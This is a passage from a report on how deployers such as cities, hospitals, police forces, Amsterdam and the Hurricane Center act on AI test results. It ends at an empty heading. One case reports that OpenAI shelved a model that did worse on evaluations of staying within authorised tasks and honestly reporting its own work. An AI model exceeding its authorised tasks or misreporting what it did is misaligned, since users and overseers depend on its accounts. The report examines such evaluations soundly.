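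This is partly because cities buy AI through procedures designed for ordinary goods and software. Their IT staff typically check whether a product is secure, easy to use and compatible with existing systems. They seldom ask how often its output is correct, because they assume working software does what its makers intended. But a form-checking tool can run as designed and still misread a third of handwritten forms.

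In one city, ten employees scored each bid on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then invited the top three suppliers to give live demonstrations. Johnson and colleagues found that sales staff used such demonstrations to strongly influence what cities believed about AI. Suppliers can usually choose the examples they demonstrate, so a smooth demonstration is weak evidence of how a system will handle a city's own cases.

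Many purchases skip even this step. City rules require competitive bidding only above a certain price, and in some cities employees can buy cheaper tools without telling anyone. Cities can also "piggyback" on another government's contract, often without renegotiating the terms. One procurement director defended price thresholds as a way to concentrate on the riskiest projects, though a free chatbot can mislead a resident about benefits as easily as an expensive one.

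Some agencies now ask suppliers directly about performance. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 questions for suppliers. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. Another supplier claimed 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test.

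The coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable list, and several suppliers told interviewers they used the form to attract customers. Suppliers also worried about giving competitors sensitive information. The coalition mainly reviews answers for completeness rather than accuracy, so a supplier can satisfy it with a vague answer.

Not every buyer wanted more detail. One agency employee did not care how a system worked, only how it solved the problem. That is reasonable, but the employee would still need test results to know how often the system solved it.

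Suppliers and agencies both acknowledged that agency staff may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. Neither study gave buyers a set of results and checked what they concluded, so they don't show how many would misread a good record. The city sample also overrepresented large cities, and employees of smaller ones more often felt unprepared, so the typical American city is probably less prepared than those in the study.

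### How specialists use benchmark scores

Even people who understand benchmarks well seldom base a decision on a score alone. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States for *More than Marketing?* (2024). All had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. Most had technical jobs, but one was a nurse and another a venture capitalist.

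All three groups used benchmarks to compare models. A bad score had more influence than a good one, because it could rule a model out, whereas a good score did not guarantee that anyone would use the model. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project.

Researchers often treated a better benchmark score as success in itself, partly because a method that doesn't beat the benchmark is hard to publish. People in product and policy work needed to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use. A ranking doesn't show that, because the top model may still make too many mistakes and a lower-ranked one may be adequate. One software developer had never seen anyone base a product launch decision on a benchmark.

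The interviewees' main complaint was that benchmark tasks differ too much from real work. One interviewee who studied medical models had found that multiple-choice questions poorly reflected performance in the clinic, and the Oxford experiment with chatbots later confirmed this. A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person over time but a poor way to compare two people's health.

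Many interviewees wrote their own tests or had people try the model. One company's chief technology officer relied on manual checks because the improvements that mattered to customers were too subtle for an automated score to detect. Another interviewee needed a private safety benchmark because his company had its own policy on what counted as safe. Many interviewees found thorough human evaluation too expensive.

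Using scores only to eliminate weak candidates saves time but can eliminate the best one. Suppose a rival to the benefits office's tool gets 94 per cent of forms right, whether typed or handwritten. It would score 94 on the supplier's mostly typed test, and the manager might drop it for the tool that scored 95. On her own forms, the rival would get 94 per cent right and the tool she chose would get 80. Even if her clerks used that tool only on typed forms, the office would get 93.2 per cent right overall.

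Most of these interviewees built or studied AI, so they had skills that a benefits office lacks. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) argue in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* that organisations without evaluation staff have to rely on ready-made assessments, which rarely address their own questions. The interviews show why specialists look beyond benchmark scores, but not how common the practice is, because the sample was only 19 people, recruited largely through professional contacts and social media.

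### What readers find missing

For the Evaluation Cards project, Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who run AI evaluations or use them in policy work. The interviews took place between February and April 2026, and the paper gives their number as 12 in some places and 10 in others. The interviewers asked what people were trying to decide from test results and what information was usually missing, and four concerns recurred.

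| Concern | What the reader wants to know | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else repeat the test? | Nearly all technical evaluators, most policy interviewees |
| Completeness | Is there enough background to interpret the score? | Mainly policy interviewees and others who interpret scores for decisions |
| Provenance | Did the developer or an outsider report the result? | All policy interviewees |
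| Comparability | Did different testers use similar enough methods to compare scores? | Both groups |

Ten interviewees also discussed the problem of reducing a benchmark to a single score when some parts are harder than others, as with typed and handwritten forms.

The paper does not rank the four concerns, so it doesn't show which missing item should rule out a result on its own. That probably depends on the decision. A buyer comparing two products needs to know that the tests were alike, while a buyer considering only one may care more about who ran the test.

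All the policy interviewees also wanted clear conclusions, because policymakers have little time for technical detail. Reuel and colleagues responded with two views of the same record. The research view lists each missing setting, and the summary view gives a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A reader can understand that sentence without knowing whether the missing fact could change the score by one point or twenty.

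The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks, and none had a job buying systems for an office. This may be why none of the four concerns covers the mix of cases a buyer handles or how well the buyer's staff do without the system.

### Local checks at American hospitals

A deployer can make up for many gaps in a test record by checking the system on its own cases. The American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey asks hospitals what share of their predictive models have been evaluated with data from the hospital or its health system. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs* in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65 per cent of more than 2,400 hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61 per cent had evaluated them locally for accuracy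 and 44 per cent for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for one group of patients.

These figures probably leave out hospitals that had checked only some of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the answers to the same survey and the next one.

| Local evaluation, among hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
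|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, any models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, any models | 73% | 74% |
| Monitoring after introduction, all or most models | not asked | 58% |
| Monitoring after introduction, any models | not asked | 79% |

The *Health Affairs* figures are close to those for "all or most models", so a hospital that had checked three of its ten models would probably count as not evaluating them. The share of hospitals doing any checks hardly changed between the two years, but more of them checked most of their models.

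In 2024, 82 per cent of hospitals said they had checked the accuracy of at least some models and 15 per cent answered "don't know", leaving about 3 per cent that reported checking none. The respondent is typically the chief information officer, who may not know what each department has tested.

Hospitals with more resources checked more of their models. In 2024, 76 per cent of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41 per cent of independent hospitals. A year earlier the figures were 66 and 44 per cent, so the gap grew from 22 to 35 points. Among critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, the share stayed at 59 per cent, while among other hospitals it rose from 63 to 74 per cent. Nong and colleagues also found more local evaluation at hospitals with higher profit margins.

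The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. An evaluation with data from anywhere in the health system counts, so twenty member hospitals could all answer yes because of a single test. This matters because hospitals can have different patients, and the right settings can vary a lot from place to place, as the sepsis alarm shows.

Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to report local checks. Nong and colleagues attribute this to expertise, since building a model and evaluating one take similar skills. But hospitals that buy models need local checks more, because the developer may have built the model for very different patients.

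Organisations that buy from a large supplier sometimes do more checks than those that don't. In 2024, 80 per cent of hospitals using the leading health record supplier had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52 per cent of those using other suppliers. The leading supplier may make local checks easier, or its customers may have more money and staff, which the comparison does not adjust for.

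Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found from the 2025 survey that the share of hospitals with generative AI integrated into their health records rose from 32 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent. Their article doesn't cover local evaluation, so the latest figures on that come from 2024 and concern only predictive models. The most common use in 2025, at 73 per cent of hospitals, was software that writes clinical notes from recordings of consultations. Before checking such software, a hospital would have to decide what counts as an error in a note, which is harder than counting missed cases of sepsis.

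### Checking a system and changing its use

A hospital that evaluates a model does not necessarily change how its staff use it. Two hospitals might test a sepsis alarm on their own patients and find that only 12 per cent of its alarms are right. One might leave it running as before, while the other uses it only on wards where nurses have time to check each alarm. Both would report in the survey that they had evaluated the alarm for accuracy. The survey question also doesn't cover how many patients were in the test, whether the test came before the purchase, or whether anyone told the nurses the result.

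In the survey, 74 per cent of hospitals in 2024 named more than one group as accountable for evaluation, and 66 per cent had a committee or task force for predictive models. Several groups may catch more problems than one, but each may assume that another has done the evaluation.

Hospitals also have a reason to present themselves well, since regulators and patients expect them to check their tools. The response rate was 58 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers for differences in size, ownership and other characteristics, but weighting can't fully correct the results if hospitals with good evaluation programmes were more likely to respond. Researchers could learn more by asking each hospital to describe its latest evaluation and any change it made as a result, then comparing the answers with its records.

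### What organisations use instead of test records

Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often treat a supplier's SOC 2 reports (which cover how the supplier protects customers' data) and ISO certificates as signs of sound basic practice. No comparably established certificate covers a model's accuracy or bias in a particular setting.

Others ask people they know. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that they learned from peer networks, the GovAI Coalition and paid consultants, though those in smaller cities were less likely to know what help was available. A peer's experience comes from real use, but it reflects the peer's own cases. A benefits office that receives mostly typed forms could honestly recommend the form-checking tool to an office where it would do badly.

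A deployer that has a good relationship with its supplier can also get information that a public form does not provide. One agency employee described a supplier that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it did not expect the agency to use the answer against it. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest treating vague answers as a reason to ask more. In one FactSheet, the supplier answered a question about poor operating conditions by saying that results "totally depend on the use case". The benefits office manager could reply that 60 per cent of her forms are handwritten and ask for results on those, but only if she already suspects that handwriting matters.

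Local trials are the most informative substitute, because they use the organisation's own cases and staff. One city worked with academic researchers to evaluate a trial of a generative AI tool. But cities often had to sign a contract before they could use a paid system, so trials came after the main decision.

A contract can protect a buyer that has little evidence about how an AI system performs. The GovAI Coalition's standard terms require suppliers to deal with AI incidents and let governments monitor and audit performance. Some cities also negotiate over who pays if someone sues them for bias. Such terms give the supplier a reason to prevent errors, but they help only with errors that somebody notices. Compensation paid to the city also may not reach a resident who wrongly lost benefits.

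Buyers also have to foresee problems when they negotiate. After harms appeared in use, three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to, and one city discovered that its contract allowed it only five support calls. Cheap tools and piggyback contracts often come with terms the city never negotiated. If the benefits office manager can't test the tool before signing, she could ask for the right to cancel should its accuracy on a sample of the office's own typed and handwritten forms fall below an agreed level.

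## Case reports of deployers who had test results

A survey can show that a hospital tested its sepsis alarm, but it seldom shows what the hospital did next. Official documents and news investigations give a fuller account for American schools with weapons scanners, British police forces, the city of Amsterdam, the US National Hurricane Center and the AI company OpenAI.

All five cases made the news, so they can't show how often deployers misuse test results. Newspapers don't cover an office that reads its supplier's figures, runs a short trial and gets the service it expected. Most of the deployers are also public bodies, which have to disclose more than private companies do. But one well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, or that a supposed safeguard can fail.

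### Weapons scanners in American schools

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells scanners that people walk through to enter schools, stadiums and hospitals. More than 800 schools in 40 states had them, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In November 2024 the FTC announced a complaint against Evolv and a settlement. It alleged that the company had misrepresented the scanners by telling buyers they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, be more accurate than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70 per cent.

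*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the first charge as one of making "false and unsubstantiated claims" about effectiveness. A school has no better grounds for relying on an unsubstantiated claim than on a false one, even though the unsubstantiated claim might turn out to be true. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the complaint's allegation that calling the product a "weapons detection" system was "solely a marketing distinction", because it detects only metal. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, the scanners missed some weapons, including a seven-inch knife that someone then used in a school stabbing.

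According to the FTC, the schools' reliance on the scanner went wrong because of what they were told about it. They received promises about its performance instead of the figures they needed, which were the share of guns and knives it found, its false alarm rate, and the same two figures for an ordinary metal detector.

A school can learn the false alarm rate within days, because staff have to search every pupil whose laptop sets off the scanner. To measure the rate of missed weapons, staff would have to carry test weapons through the scanner, since nobody counts the knives that get through undetected. Even if the scanner caught all of 20 test weapons, it could still be missing up to 14 per cent of the weapons that pass through it.

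The settlement let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, from the newsletter Hunterbrook, reports that schools nevertheless kept the scanners. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that some Utah schools had problems with the scanners while others valued them as a deterrent. Keeping a scanner isn't necessarily overreliance, since it may discourage pupils from bringing knives even if it would miss some knives. The danger is that guards at a school that keeps its scanner as a deterrent will assume that anyone who passes through without an alarm is unarmed.

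### Facial recognition in British policing

British police forces had much better information. They can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, provides this system as part of the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software lists photographs whose similarity to the suspect's picture exceeds a set threshold, and trained officers then compare the faces by eye.

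The Home Office commissioned tests of the software so that police forces could assure themselves that they were meeting their legal equality duties, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the tests. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images. In 3,513 searches the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not.

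| Match threshold | Found the right person, when in the database | Listed a wrong person, when the right one was absent | The same, for Black women | The same, for white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

This test record is unusually useful because it shows what a deployer gains and loses at each setting, and for whom, but some of its figures are imprecise. The 9.9 per cent figure comes from photographs of only 60 Black women and has a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 15 per cent. The figure for white women at the same threshold probably reflects a single false match. These figures let newspapers report that the system wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women, but the true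 ratio could be much smaller or larger. At a threshold of 0.70, where there were enough false matches for a reliable comparison, the ratio was about five.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey published with the *Guardian*, describes what the police did with the results. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. Its documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, the number producing a possible match would fall from 14,000 to 3,500.

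So the police had a sound test and understood it well enough to choose a safer setting, then gave that setting up. Their reason deserves some weight, because a possible match is only a lead, two people check it before anyone acts on it, and a missed match may leave a violent offender free. But the figures of 56 and 14 per cent count all searches that listed anyone, so they don't measure how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. The laboratory's results don't settle this either, because its photographs were clear and well framed, and a blurred image from a security camera may score below 0.90 even against the right person's photograph. The police database is also about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. Forces would have had to follow up a sample of the lost matches to find out how many were correct.

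The laboratory also did not test the officers who check the matches, although the Home Office relies on them to prevent harm. The officers may reject nearly all the wrong matches. But in the aircraft experiments, people sometimes abandoned a correct answer after receiving wrong advice, and two faces that the software rates as similar may also look similar to an officer.

The mix of searches also matters here. The laboratory calculated who would wrongly appear at the top of the list at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37 per cent of these wrong candidates. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest figures, their share fell to 9 per cent, which was still well above their share of the arrests, about 1 per cent.

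The Home Office's summary for the public gives much less detail. It puts the chance of finding a person who is in the database at "over 99%" at the setting police use, and mentions a higher risk of wrongly listing some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what that setting was, but a reader with both documents can roughly work it out. In the laboratory's tests, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. At those thresholds, it listed a wrong person in at least a tenth of the searches for Black women who weren't in the database, a rate the summary omits.

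People who might have challenged the decision learned of the results late. The Home Office received draft findings in March 2024, and its ministers heard of the bias that October, according to another parliamentary answer (Jones, *Police*, 2026). The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the results about 20 months after the draft. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator sooner. Commissioners who oversee local police forces called the report's language technical and the safeguards inadequate (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*).

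By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a false match. The government has asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias affected anyone. It has also bought a replacement with settings that produce no significant differences between groups. The Home Office plans to use the test results to choose the new system's settings and train its operators. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all forces to test routinely for bias.

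Forces will need to choose the new setting from scratch, because the same threshold gives different results in different software. In 2023 the same laboratory found that two forces could avoid significant differences between groups by setting another company's system to 0.6, Computer Weekly reported. Using 0.6 on the national database would have made the bias far worse.

### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

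Amsterdam tested its own system on local cases before using it, but the results didn't hold up. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing Smart Check in 2019, a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, age or nationality.

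The city then ran the model on about a year of real applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city retrained the model, giving some past cases more weight than others, and most of these differences disappeared. In internal tests, the new version was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

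Whether the first model was biased, and against whom, depended on the measure. Lighthouse gives these figures for it.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first two measures, but on the third, its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the first measure so that needless investigations would fall evenly on both groups. Retraining narrowed the gap between the groups on that measure but widened it on the third. It also widened the gap between parents and other applicants. Describing the model as "fair" in a test record would have been accurate only for the measure and groups the city had chosen.

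The Municipality of Amsterdam was confident enough in its model for screening benefit applications to publish its conclusions before the pilot. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the city's public register of algorithms, stated that the model could judge which applications to investigate "better than a staff member" and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer had approved the project. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which had no technical role in the project, objected in 2022 that screening everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

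In the mid-2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, so the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. In November the city stopped the project, which had cost roughly €535,000.

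The test results did not predict how the model would perform in use. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse concludes that the model therefore flagged applications at too low a score, which the city could easily have corrected. The change in bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. If it wrongly flagged 22 per cent more women than men, that would be 98 women and 80 men, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

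The project's manager wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Stopping was still reasonable on the evidence, because using the model meant investigating more people without finding more problems. But the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Few deployers measure the existing process as the city did, but the city then left the caseworkers' process unchanged.

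### Hurricane forecasting

The National Hurricane Center learns within days how accurate each forecast was. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters predict the storm's position and strongest winds for up to five days ahead. After each season, they compare their forecasts, and those of the computer models they consulted, with what the storms did.

An error in nautical miles depends on how hard the storms were to predict, so the center also calculates skill:

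skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple model that uses the storm's recent movement and the behaviour of past storms, but not the current state of the atmosphere. In 2025 the official two-day forecasts for the Atlantic missed a storm's position by 53 nautical miles on average, a skill of 72 per cent, which implies that the baseline missed by about 190. Measuring skill also protects forecasters from blame for errors that arise because storms are harder to predict. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in wind speed forecasts that year were up to 50 per cent larger than usual. The baseline's errors were up to 90 per cent larger, so the storms had been harder to predict and the forecasters' skill had held up.

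The center first used AI models in its live forecasts in 2025, after testing them with its partners. Cangialosi and colleagues compared one of these models, from Google DeepMind, with the official forecasts for the same storms at the same times.

| 2025 season | DeepMind's model compared with official forecasts |
|---|---|
| Atlantic, storm's path | slightly better up to three days ahead |
| Atlantic, wind speed | similar at most ranges, worse at 12 hours and four days |
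| Eastern Pacific, storm's path | better from two to five days ahead |
| Eastern Pacific, wind speed | best single model up to two days ahead, but behind specialised hurricane models after that |

A forecaster can act on a record like this because it shows when to follow the model and when to prefer something else. A single verdict on each model wouldn't be enough. In 2025, for example, an AI model from the European forecasting centre predicted storms' paths extremely well but had no skill at predicting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). For wind speed in 2026, a method that combines several models was the best guide up to 6 September, while DeepMind's model had kept pace with the official forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

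The center's staff also avoid judging a model by a single success. Slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, show that DeepMind's model did best at forecasting the path of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, and roughly matched or slightly beat the official forecast. Asked about that storm in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett called it "just one example" and pointed out that traditional models had done better on others. He described 2024 and 2025 as years of learning and building trust, after which the center was ready to add AI models to its regular tools.

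In the same interview he recommended the official forecast as more skilful than any single model. It was more skilful than the models with a three-year record in the Atlantic, but DeepMind's model, in its first season, had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecast at several lead times. Forecasters could see the model's output as they wrote their own forecasts, so they would have done slightly better at those lead times by copying it.

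This may be mild, correctable underreliance. Nobody could have known before the 2025 season that the model would do so well, and one Atlantic season contains only a few hundred forecasts of a dozen or so storms. The center also wants forecasts that don't shift sharply every six hours, since people use them to decide whether to evacuate. If the model stays ahead in the yearly comparisons, the center will have reason to follow it more closely.

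### OpenAI's unreleased model

OpenAI both develops models and runs the products that use them, so the people deciding whether to deploy a model can see every test result. In September 2026, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October, where it was meant to do more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

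*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it accurately reported what it had done. These evaluations matter more when humans are less involved, because a user who isn't watching an agent has to rely on its own account of its work. The predecessor was the right comparison because OpenAI's customers already had it, and a new model that was more capable but less honest could have left them worse off.

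OpenAI had already made some tests binding. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which covers an earlier model, describes an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. A company that agrees beforehand to stop if a result is bad will find it harder to explain that result away when a launch is a few weeks off.

As far as an outsider can tell, every step from test to decision worked. But the news reports don't include scores, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would have released a slightly better one. Nobody can check whether the tests were right either, because the model never reached customers and so there is no record of its behaviour in use.

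### When deployers corrected their reliance

| Deployer | Who could check results locally | How soon errors became visible | Who bore the cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | schools, with test weapons | false alarms at once, missed weapons seldom | pupils and staff |
| Police forces | forces, by following up matches | missing leads within weeks, false matches perhaps never | people wrongly listed, and victims of offenders not found |
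| Amsterdam | the city | within months | applicants, then the city's budget |
| Hurricane Center | the center | within five days | people in the storm's path |
| OpenAI | only OpenAI | before release | OpenAI, through a cancelled launch |

Amsterdam, the Hurricane Center and OpenAI changed their plans in response to their test results. The police did too, but only for a month. The schools seem to have mostly kept to their plans, although they may have had good reasons.

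Good information wasn't enough to make deployers correct their mistakes. The police had the most detailed test record of the five cases, from an independent laboratory, but went back to a setting they knew was biased. A deployer also doesn't have to suffer from its mistakes to correct them. The Hurricane Center's forecasters check every forecast, even though they don't lose their homes when one is wrong.

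A more promising explanation is that deployers respond to the errors they can see. When the police raised the threshold, every force noticed within weeks that it had fewer leads. Nobody noticed the matching benefit, because people who are no longer wrongly listed never learn of it. In a school with a scanner, the opposite happens. Staff deal with false alarms every morning but may never see a missed knife. If they respond by paying less attention to alarms, they will miss more knives. Hurricane forecasters see errors in every direction, because they can compare each forecast with the path the storm took.

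The three deployers that changed course had also decided beforehand what they would measure. Amsterdam judged its pilot on whether the model was unbiased and whether it beat caseworkers. OpenAI had an evaluation that could block a model, and the Hurricane Center has used much the same method for decades. Wilding and Boffey mention no agreed limit on false matches that the police would have broken by lowering the threshold again.

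Five cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered. The three deployers that changed course also had their own data scientists or meteorologists, and none of them depended on the new system for work already under way. Amsterdam could go back to its caseworkers and OpenAI to its previous model, while police forces had used facial searches for a decade and relied on the leads. Deployers may find it easier to turn down a new system than to give up one they already use. Researchers could test this by following many deployers from before they adopt a system and recording how each responds to bad test results.

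## Proposed report formats, tried on one example

British police forces had a detailed test record because the Home Office commissioned one from a national laboratory. Few deployers can do the same, so several research groups have proposed standard formats that would lead developers and testers to publish more. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that model cards serve model developers better than the people who later use the models. Most of the new formats are also for specialists, and only a few start from the decision a deployer has to make.

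### Formats for developers and testers

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. Developers using it state how many questions the test contained, which version of the model took it, how uncertain the score is and how well people did on similar questions. They also state which results would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out. Similarly, the benefits office's supplier would state the handwriting score below which the tool is unsuitable for handwritten forms. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three developers' reports that predated it.

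*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that testers state who they are, what they tested and how, what access and time they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They would also state what would make the results out of date, such as retraining the model or using it in a new setting. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 0 to 2 on each item. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the testers examined, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. None stated when its results would expire.

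*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sheet that describes the test itself, so one sheet can serve every model tested with it. The sheet has 27 questions on matters such as the source of the data, how answers are marked and known weaknesses. One question is whether the test's designers meant it for research, guiding development, choosing between models or judging readiness for use. The sample sheet for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, includes an estimate that 5 per cent of the labels are wrong and a warning against using the test to judge medical imaging. A hospital buyer could act on that warning without understanding the rest of the sheet.

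*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) tested a report format on people choosing a model. The paper's software drafts a report on a model's risks in particular uses and ways to reduce each one, drawing on 2,672 model cards with distinct risk sections and 649 reported incidents. In the main study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for tasks in the media industry. They gave better reasons for their choices and decided more cautiously with the new report than with an ordinary model card. The designers and media professionals resemble a deployer's staff, but extra caution is an improvement only if the model's risks justify it.

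### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards, the project whose audit found basic settings missing from most published scores, is also a reporting format. Reuel and colleagues based it on their interviews and a review of 52 papers. It gives every score an address with up to five levels, so a result on part of a test is harder to mistake for a result on the whole test.

| Level | Meaning | Published example | Equivalent at the benefits office |
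|---|---|---|---|
| Family | related tests | MATH | form-checking tests |
| Composite | a named collection of tests | Artificial Analysis | the supplier's set of tests |
| Benchmark | one test with its own data | MATH-500 | the completeness test |
| Split | part of that test | advanced mathematics | handwritten forms |
| Metric | the scoring rule | accuracy | share of forms marked correctly |

At the benefits office, the full address would lead to the 68 per cent figure for handwritten forms. But the format only organises what others have published, so if the supplier published only the overall figure of 95 per cent, the level for handwritten forms would be empty.

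The platform then adds four signals. The reproducibility signal flags missing settings, but only from a minimum set, so a result can pass even if its report omits the hardware or the random seed.

The completeness signal is an average over 28 fields of information about the benchmark:

completeness = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) / 28

Each s is 1 if the field is filled in, 0 if it is empty, and a fraction if only some of its parts are filled in. All fields have equal weight, so an empty field lowers the score by 3.6 percentage points, whether it covers the test's limitations or its maintenance status.

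The provenance signal shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score, whether more than one party reported it, and which risks the benchmark concerns. It relies on the reporting organisation's own description of its relationship to the developer.

The comparability signal warns of disagreement between scores for the same model on the same test when

(highest score − lowest score) / (top of scale − bottom of scale) > 0.05

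For accuracy, this means a gap of more than five percentage points. If the supplier reported 95 per cent and the benefits office reported 80, the gap would trigger a warning that lists differences in settings. The list would not include differences in case mix, so the manager would still not know why the scores differed unless both reports gave separate results for typed and handwritten forms.

Some warnings may also be mistaken, because the software has to recognise when different names refer to the same thing. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names of each type, the software had matched 98.3 per cent of models correctly, but only 86.7 per cent of metrics and 77.4 per cent of benchmarks. They acknowledge that confusing two benchmarks can create a false disagreement.

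Readers see the plain-language summary view unless they switch to the research view. The summary has three fixed notes on each benchmark: what it measures, its main caveat and whom it is intended for. A deployer could use this view, but Reuel and colleagues planned for three typical users: a technical evaluator, a policy official and a model developer. The cards do not show whether a score is good enough for a particular job, and they cover only language models. Interviewees who tried the platform generally liked it, and one said it saved a great deal of time. The team plans a systematic usability study.

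### Formats that start from the deployer

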